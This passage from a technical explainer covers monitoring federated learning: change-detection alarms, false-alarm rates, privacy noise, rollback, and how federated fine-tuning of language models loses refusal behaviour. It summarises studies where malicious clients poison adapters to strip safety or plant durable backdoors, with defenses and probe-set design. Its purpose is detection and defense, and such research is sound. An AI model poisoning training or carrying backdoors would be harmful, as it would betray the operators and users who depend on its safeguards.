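The alarm comes in round 7. No reading exceeds 2, so a limit on single readings would probably have missed the change. But the seven readings average 1.14, and seven independent readings from an unchanged model would average that much only about once in 800 cases.

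Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance to half the change that the operator wants to detect, or 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation. The limit then determines how often false alarms occur. SAS, a maker of statistical software, describes choosing both numbers by the average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm. The average run length should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change.

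With the values above, a standard approximation gives about 340 rounds between false alarms and about eight rounds to detect a rise of one standard deviation. An alert on any single reading above 2.75 would produce false alarms equally often but take about 25 rounds to detect the same rise.

False alarms can be made much rarer without delaying detection much. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives the classical result that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. For a rise of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 4.6 rounds.

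These figures assume that the readings are independent and that their normal level is known. If the normal level rises by half a standard deviation, perhaps because students return to school and type differently, the rise uses up the entire allowance and a false alarm occurs about every 27 rounds. If the operator avoids this by continually recalculating the normal level from recent rounds, a slow decline becomes part of the normal level, as it did in BaFFLe. It is safer to keep a fixed reference and change it only after somebody has examined the cause of the shift.

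### How many alarms are real?

A false alarm rate of 2% sounds low, and BaFFLe's clients achieved about that on photographs. But suppose that only one round in 1,000 is poisoned and that the detector catches every one. In 100,000 rounds there are 100 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 5% of alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of rounds is poisoned, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and its false alarm rate is $f$, then

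$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} .$$

| Poisoned rounds | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real, if the detector misses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% in each of two independent tests, both positive | 71% |
| 1 in 10 | 2% | 85% |

The last row might describe ten banks, one of which is malicious and occasionally sends a poisoned update. The same detector is much more informative there than in a phone system, where attackers are rare.

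A second test helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. Testing on fresh clients can rule out an alarm caused by an unlucky choice of test data, but not one caused by a harmless change in the model itself. BaFFLe's votes have the same limitation.

An operator who watches more figures gets more false alarms. With 14 independent daily tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, at least one gives a false alarm on 51% of days. In a system like FedDrift, where every client runs its own detector, 1,000 clients with a false alarm rate of 1% would produce an average of ten false alarms per step.

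Small amounts of data make this worse, as *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) found outside federated learning. Singh ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on census data with 14 features, drawing each day's batch from the same unchanged data. The table shows two of them. The population stability index, widely used in industry, divides a feature's values into ten ranges and compares how many examples fall into each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of values.

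| Examples per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a false alarm, population stability index | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Days with a false alarm, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With 50 examples, each range contains about five, so chance alone changes the proportions considerably. A phone might easily have no more than 50 examples in a day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did much better here and also detected up to 90% of the days with real drift. A third detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised few false alarms but detected almost none of the drift.

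The usual remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive. However, his detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without it, so they do not support the first claim.

### What privacy noise does to an alert

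Suppose 1,000 clients each test the model on one task and report whether it failed. Normally it fails for 2% of them, and after a harmful change for 4%. Without noise, the standard error of the normal rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1{,}000}} = 0.0044,$$

so the rise of 0.02 is about 4.5 standard errors, and the operator will almost certainly notice it.

Now suppose that each client randomises its answer before sending it. At a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ of 1, it reports the truth with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%, and otherwise reports the opposite. Most reported failures then come from clients for which the model worked. The expected share of reported failures rises from 27.8% to 28.7%, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

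| How the system protects the answers | Expected reports of failure, before and after | Standard error of the count | Rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20 → 40 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Noise added once, to the total ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 20 → 40 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Each client randomises its answer ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 278 → 287 | 14.2 | 0.65 |

The last two rows have the same privacy parameter but very different effects on the alert. An operator who sees only randomised answers needs about 48,000 clients to get as clear a signal as 1,000 would give without noise. If a trusted execution environment adds up the true answers and releases a noisy total, the noise hardly matters, but the clients have to trust the hardware instead of their own randomisation.

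A cumulative sum can recover some of the lost sensitivity. At 0.65 standard errors per round, the alarm described above would take about 17 rounds, compared with one or two without noise. A phone system can use different people in each round, but in a group of hospitals the same clients would have to answer all 17 times. Simply adding the privacy losses from each round, their total would rise from 1 to 17.

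Theory leads to a similar conclusion. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) studies clients that randomise their own data at a privacy parameter of 1 or less. In the problem it analyses, the detection delay scales with the inverse square of that parameter, so halving the parameter makes the delay about four times as long.

Xie and Zhang instead have a trusted party compute the cumulative sum and add noise to both the sum and the alarm threshold. When the privacy parameter is above a critical value, the detection delay approaches that of the method without privacy as false alarms become very rare. Below that value, their upper bound on the delay grows as the parameter shrinks, but only in inverse proportion to it. In simulations of a small change, where the critical value was 0.8, delays at 0.8 and 1 were close to those without privacy, and delays at smaller values were longer.

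### After an alarm

Since most alarms in a phone system may be false, the first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse. The operator can hold the next release, which leaves users with the version they already have. Training can continue on a separate copy, but the operator should not replace the last trusted version with it.

The next step is to retest with fresh clients and run the four-score comparison, which also shows whether restoring an earlier version would help. In the second case above, the old model scores 91% on the new data and the new model scores 83%, so restoring the old one would regain eight points. In the first case, restoring the old model would lose a point, and the current model needs training on the new data.

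An operator can restore only the versions it has kept. Google's 2019 system stored the global model after every round. For a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters at four bytes each, 10,000 versions take up 56 gigabytes. For a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, they would take up 20 terabytes. Keeping only the last 100 versions and every hundredth one before that would reduce the 20 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes.

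The version just before the alarm is usually the wrong one to restore. In the CUSUM example, the sum was last at zero after round 1, so the change most likely began in round 2, and the model from round 6 had probably been deteriorating for five rounds. This estimate is uncertain, so it is sensible to go back somewhat further and test several versions.

The operator can then investigate the period in which the change began. It can check whether the training program, phone software, learning rate, privacy noise or mix of clients changed. A consortium can ask the hospital concerned whether it has new equipment or new labelling rules. In a system like Google's newest one, only a program that the access policy already allows can read the uploaded data, and the operator should start any investigation that needs that data before the decryption keys expire.

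Finally, training can resume from the restored version. If the cause was a bug, the operator has to fix it first. If it was a malicious client that the operator can't identify, the same client may attack again.

*Neurotoxin* (2022) describes backdoors as temporary and reports that, for many attacks, honest clients' training erases the backdoor once the attacker is gone. But some backdoors last much longer than others, as the Cornell word model showed. Among the photograph backdoors, the one for cars in front of a striped wall worked better than the one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest this may be because green cars more closely resemble honest clients' pictures.

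In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 photographs, with FLAME as the defence. Only honest clients trained the model after that. The success rates of two older kinds of backdoor gradually declined, but the rate for the paper's new kind stayed high. Although this is only one test, by the designers of the attack, it shows that a period of training by honest clients alone does not guarantee a model free of backdoors.

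After a confirmed attack, the operator is therefore safer restoring a version from before the attacker first took part, if it can establish when that was. In this experiment that would have meant discarding all 400 rounds and everything trained since. An operator that has reconstructed a working trigger can test the stored versions with it and may be able to keep some of that training.

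## Loss of safe behaviour in federated language models

Most of the alarms described so far count errors, but a language model that writes whole answers can also change in ways that error counts don't detect. For example, it may stop refusing dangerous requests while still answering ordinary questions as well as before.

### Training a small adapter

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Changing every parameter of a large model takes more memory and bandwidth than most clients have. In federated systems they usually freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If $W$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables:

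$$W' = W + AB^{\top}, \qquad A \text{ of size } m \times k, \quad B \text{ of size } n \times k .$$

The client trains $k(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and $k=8$, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which the server sends out the adapter and combines the clients' changes by federated averaging.

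Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately can give a different result from averaging their product. If one client has $A=B=1$ and another has $A=B=-1$, both make a correction of +1, but $A$ and $B$ each average to zero, so the combined correction is zero. Clients that start each round from the same adapter will rarely differ this much, but testing their models still can't replace testing the global one.

Each client also has to run the frozen model, however small the adapter is. Daly and colleagues report that deployed systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and that phones' limited memory and computing power had become the main obstacle. The federated experiments below simulate 10 to 100 clients with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they resemble a group of institutions more than a phone network.

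### Six silent failures

Oh and Bui use the term "silent failures" for harmful changes in behaviour that are hard to detect because federated learning hides the data and the intermediate results. They distinguish six:

| Failure | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | The model treats demographic groups more unequally | Difference in score between two groups |
| Confidence miscalibration | The model is confident in wrong answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
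| Fairness collapse | The model serves some clients much worse than others | Standard deviation of the clients' scores |
| Adaptation misalignment | Training on a narrow task displaces general abilities or safe behaviour | Loss on the original model's tasks |
| Out-of-domain degradation | A model adapted to one client fails on another's data | Score on other clients' data |
| Alignment erosion | Safe or truthful behaviour declines over many rounds | Compliance with a list of rules |

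Oh and Bui also rated twelve benchmarks, or standard test collections, on whether they measure these failures. Four of the six benchmarks for centrally trained models directly measure alignment erosion, but none of the six for federated models do, and none of those six measure miscalibration even indirectly. Oh and Bui acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective.

Their paper is an argument and a survey, and does not measure any silent failure in a federated system. Its central claim, that privacy measures make harm harder to detect, applies to some failures more than others. In most designs the server has the global model and can test it with any prompt, so it can check without client data whether the model still refuses to explain how to build a bomb. But the server needs the clients' help to find out whether the model is overconfident about one hospital's patients, or how a model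 behaves after a phone has adapted it to its owner.

### What harmful clients did to refusals

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much damage a minority of clients can do. Ten clients trained an adapter for Llama2-7B over 100 rounds, with three taking part in each round. Seven of the ten trained on ordinary conversations, and the other three trained on examples in which a model complies with dangerous requests.

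The researchers then tested the global model on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and scored its answers in several ways. One method searches for typical refusal phrases. Another uses MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. They measured usefulness by the model's score out of ten on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a general test. The table shows the results for one of their four combinations of datasets.

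| | Refusal phrases | Judged safe | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful clients | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| Three harmful clients | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| Three harmful clients, best of six robust alternatives to averaging | 55.4% | 27.9% | 4.16 |
| Three harmful clients, model repaired after training | 77.3% | 84.2% | 4.23 |

The share of answers judged safe fell by 40 percentage points while usefulness barely changed, much as the Cornell models kept their accuracy. In a larger test, where 30 of the 100 clients were harmful, the share of safe answers fell from 54.6% to 9.4%.

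Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of harmful clients. These are their results for Llama3.1-8B with the same two datasets:

| Harmful clients | Refusal phrases | Judged safe | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 20% | 60.8% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 30% | 51.7% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 50% | 45.8% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

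Here usefulness rose as safety fell, so an operator who watched only the usefulness score would have thought the training was going well. With a different set of honest conversations, usefulness fell slightly. Most of the damage had already occurred at 20%, the smallest share tested. We can't tell from either study what a single harmful bank in a group of ten would do, let alone one phone in 10,000.

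Robust alternatives to averaging barely helped in either study. In Ye and colleagues' tests, none raised the share of answers judged safe by more than six percentage points. FLAME, which had done well on photographs in the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, raised it only from 14.8% to 18.5% in the newer study. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and harmful clients both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look alike. One method, Krum, gave no weight to two honest clients.

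Tao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish harmful clients' updates from honest ones. They trained it before the federated training began, on adapter changes from clients they knew to be honest or harmful. With 30% harmful clients, the best version of their defence brought the share judged safe back to 77.1%. This doesn't contradict the finding of Ye and colleagues, who compared updates without labelled examples to learn from. But the classifier learned from the same harmful datasets that the attackers later used, so it might not recognise other kinds of harmful data.

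The classifier also needs every client's individual update, which secure aggregation would hide. It became less precise in later rounds as the global model changed, so two of the three versions stop reassessing clients after round 20. A client that behaved well until then would keep its influence whatever it did afterwards. In the third version, each client trains a second adapter only for inspection, and a dishonest client could presumably train that adapter on harmless data.

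### Repair after training

The last row of the first table shows the effect of a short repair. After the final round, the server trained the adapter for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of normal answers and refusals written by another language model. The repaired model scored higher on MD-Judge than the model trained without harmful clients, but lower on refusal phrases. When the damaged model generated its own repair examples, 72.9% of answers were judged safe and usefulness fell to 3.73.

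Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. In their experiments, clients adapted four models to mathematics or medical exam questions, and harmful clients got the models to comply with up to 80% of dangerous requests. Repair reduced this to below 10% but considerably lowered accuracy on the task the clients had trained for. Ye and colleagues measured general usefulness, which may not reveal such a loss. An operator who repairs a model should therefore retest it on the clients' task before release.

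Repairing a model's safe behaviour does not require access to client updates, so it works with secure aggregation. Like other safety training, however, it may leave a backdoor in place.

### When the clients are honest

Safe behaviour can also decline without an attacker. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two models on two widely used collections of ordinary questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. In every case the trained model complied with more unsafe requests than the original. When they replaced the human answers with answers from one of the models, that model lost much less of its safety. The loss therefore seems to come more from the new content than from the fine-tuning process itself.

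*DataShield* (2026) suggests that models lose safe behaviour because they become more inclined to do whatever they are asked, though they still recognise harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even training on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two models.

The effect is not universal. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless training with an ordinary LoRA adapter raised a Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. None of these four studies used federated training, so they don't show whether averaging many clients' adapters would reduce or worsen the loss of safe behaviour.

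The federated experiments show that even honest clients' data affects how safely a model answers. With no harmful clients, the model of Ye and colleagues gave safe answers to 66% of harmful requests when the clients had conversations from one collection, and to 43% when they had conversations from another. The model had received no safety training beforehand, so this difference is not a loss of safety. But admitting new members could be enough to cause a similar difference in a consortium's model.

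Clients may also have unsafe data, such as angry emails or a developer's vulnerable code, without meaning any harm. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this with ten clients and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

| | Original model | After training on mixed data | With a filter on each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe requests (XSTest) | 76.0% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
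| Refuses harmless requests (XSTest) | 7.2% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Complies with direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |

The filter is a classifier with 25 million parameters, small enough for a phone. It finds unsafe requests in the client's data and replaces the answers with refusals. Deleting those examples instead worked less well, leaving the model complying with 25.6% of direct harmful requests. The filter only partly recovered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model scored 45.8% when trained on the harmless data alone, 33.9% when the unsafe data was included, and 38.9% when the filter was applied.

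About 40% of the examples in the simulation were harmful, and the researchers created many of them by reversing people's recorded preferences between a better and a worse answer. Few real groups of honest clients would have data this bad.

### Building a probe set

The server can detect such changes with a probe set, part of which tests refusals. SORRY-Bench, the collection that Fraser and colleagues used, has ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories. If a model starts complying with every request in one category, its overall refusal rate falls by only 2.3 percentage points, so the operator should also check the refusal rate in each category.

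The test set needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Some of these requests should concern particular groups and topics, because according to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients can make a federated model refuse questions on a topic of their choice.

Factual questions with known answers make up another part. Besides accuracy, the operator can check whether the model's confidence is justified. It sorts the $n$ answers into groups $B_1, B_2, \dots$ by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

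$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big| .$$

Suppose the model is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and 60% confident in 40 answers, of which 24 are right. The model is overconfident by 10 points on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points.

To check whether the model treats groups differently, the operator can write pairs of requests that differ only in a name or nationality. If the model refuses only the first version in 14 of 200 pairs and only the second in 4, the refusal rates differ by 5 percentage points. The formula for comparing two models on the same items also applies here and gives a standard error of $\sqrt{14+4}/200$, or 2.1 points.

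The refusal rate also has a sampling error. Suppose the reference model refuses 98% of 500 harmful requests and the new version refuses 95%. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{500} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} = 0.0116,$$

so the fall of 3 points is about 2.6 standard errors. Both models answered the same requests, so the operator can do better by counting the changed answers. If 18 refusals became compliance and 3 changed the other way, the difference of 15 is 3.3 times its standard error of $\sqrt{21}$.

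Neither calculation accounts for randomness in training. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different random seeds, and in the most extreme case the share of unsafe requests it complied with ranged from 73% to 82%. Answers also varied when they tested one model repeatedly with random word choice. An operator should therefore keep the test settings constant and measure how much scores vary between ordinary rounds before setting a limit.

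### Comparing with a fixed reference

Suppose the refusal rate falls by 0.2 points in every round, which is one request out of 500. As with the slow loss of accuracy described at the start, an alarm with a one-point limit would miss this if it compared each version only with the previous one:

| Round | 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 97.8% | 97% | 95% | 88% | 78% |
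| Fall since the previous round | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fall since the reference | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

A three-point limit on the difference from the starting model would trigger the alarm at about round 15. A cumulative-sum alarm could also use the starting model as its reference.

Oh and Bui argue that small losses can accumulate in this way, but nobody in these studies measured such a steady decline in a federated system. Fraser and colleagues found that further passes over the same data sometimes increased the harm and sometimes left it at the same raised level. A fixed reference is useful in both cases because it shows the total loss, however fast it happened.

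The natural baseline for comparison is the model from just before federated training, provided its behaviour was acceptable. The operator should keep that model's answers to the probe questions as well as its scores. If the operator later switches to a new judge model, the new judge can score the saved answers too, so the operator won't mistake a stricter judge for a worse model. The operator should also keep the probe questions out of any data used to repair the model, because a model trained on them could pass the test without being safe in general.

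### What the probes miss

A probe set tests only the kinds of request its designers thought to include. In the *FedDetox* experiment, the damaged model complied with nearly three times as many direct harmful requests as before, but with slightly fewer harmful requests placed inside long role-play instructions (78.5% instead of 83.6%). An operator who had tested only the role-play requests would have concluded that the model had become safer. Ordinary probes also will not reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger, which the language-model scanners described earlier are meant to find.

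Automated judges make mistakes as well. In one of the tests without harmful clients, Ye and colleagues found that 79% of answers counted as safe when classified by refusal phrases, but MD-Judge rated only 43% of the same answers safe. The judge for SORRY-Bench agrees well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But it only decides whether the model complied, and Fraser and colleagues give an example of a model that "complied" with an essentially harmless answer.

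Such mistakes can hide a real change. Suppose the judge misclassifies 10% of answers at random. The fall from 98% to 95% then looks like a fall from 88.4% to 86%, and the difference shrinks from 2.6 standard errors to 1.1. The operator would need about 2,600 requests instead of 500 to detect the fall as reliably. Having people check the changed answers may be cheaper, since there are usually few of them.

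### Testing models that stay on the device

If a phone keeps training the adapter for its owner and never returns it, the server can't test the result. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on such devices, warns that continual local updates can erode a model's safety training. Thousands of personalised versions may fail probes even when the global model passes them all.

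Oh and Bui call for tests that assess fairness, calibration and safety from combined results alone, but they don't specify a procedure. Such a procedure could build on what Daly and colleagues call federated analytics, in which devices compute statistics locally and engineers see only the totals. The server would send each phone some probe questions, and the phone would score its own model's answers and return the counts through secure aggregation. The answers should stay on the phone, because a personalised model might repeat something private. The phone would also need a way to judge the answers. The small classifier in *FedDetox* shows that a safety filter can fit on a device, though it assesses requests, not answers.

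As in other federated evaluation, an average could hide a failure on a few phones. Suppose 10,000 phones answer 20 harmful requests each. Normally their models refuse 98%, but on 100 phones the model has stopped refusing altogether, which lowers the average only to 97%. If each phone instead reports which range its score falls into, the server counts about 100 phones in the lowest range instead of none. Even with random noise with a standard deviation of 10 added to each count, the failure would be obvious.

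The server can also calculate Oh and Bui's measure of fairness collapse without seeing any individual score. Each phone sends its score $M$ and the square of that score, and secure aggregation adds them up. The standard deviation across phones is then

$$\sqrt{\text{mean}(M^2) - \text{mean}(M)^2} .$$

In this example it rises from about 3 points to about 10. The 3 points come from testing each phone on only 20 requests, so the server should run the reference model on the same phones for comparison.

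Calibration needs more care, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when results from different phones are combined. If one phone's model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and another's is right on all of them, the combined results look perfectly calibrated. Each phone should therefore calculate its own calibration error before reporting it.

A phone could also act on its test result without reporting anything. If its personalised model refused 17 or fewer of the 20 requests, the phone could switch back to the global adapter. In each test, about 0.7% of phones with a sound model would switch back by chance, losing only their personalisation.
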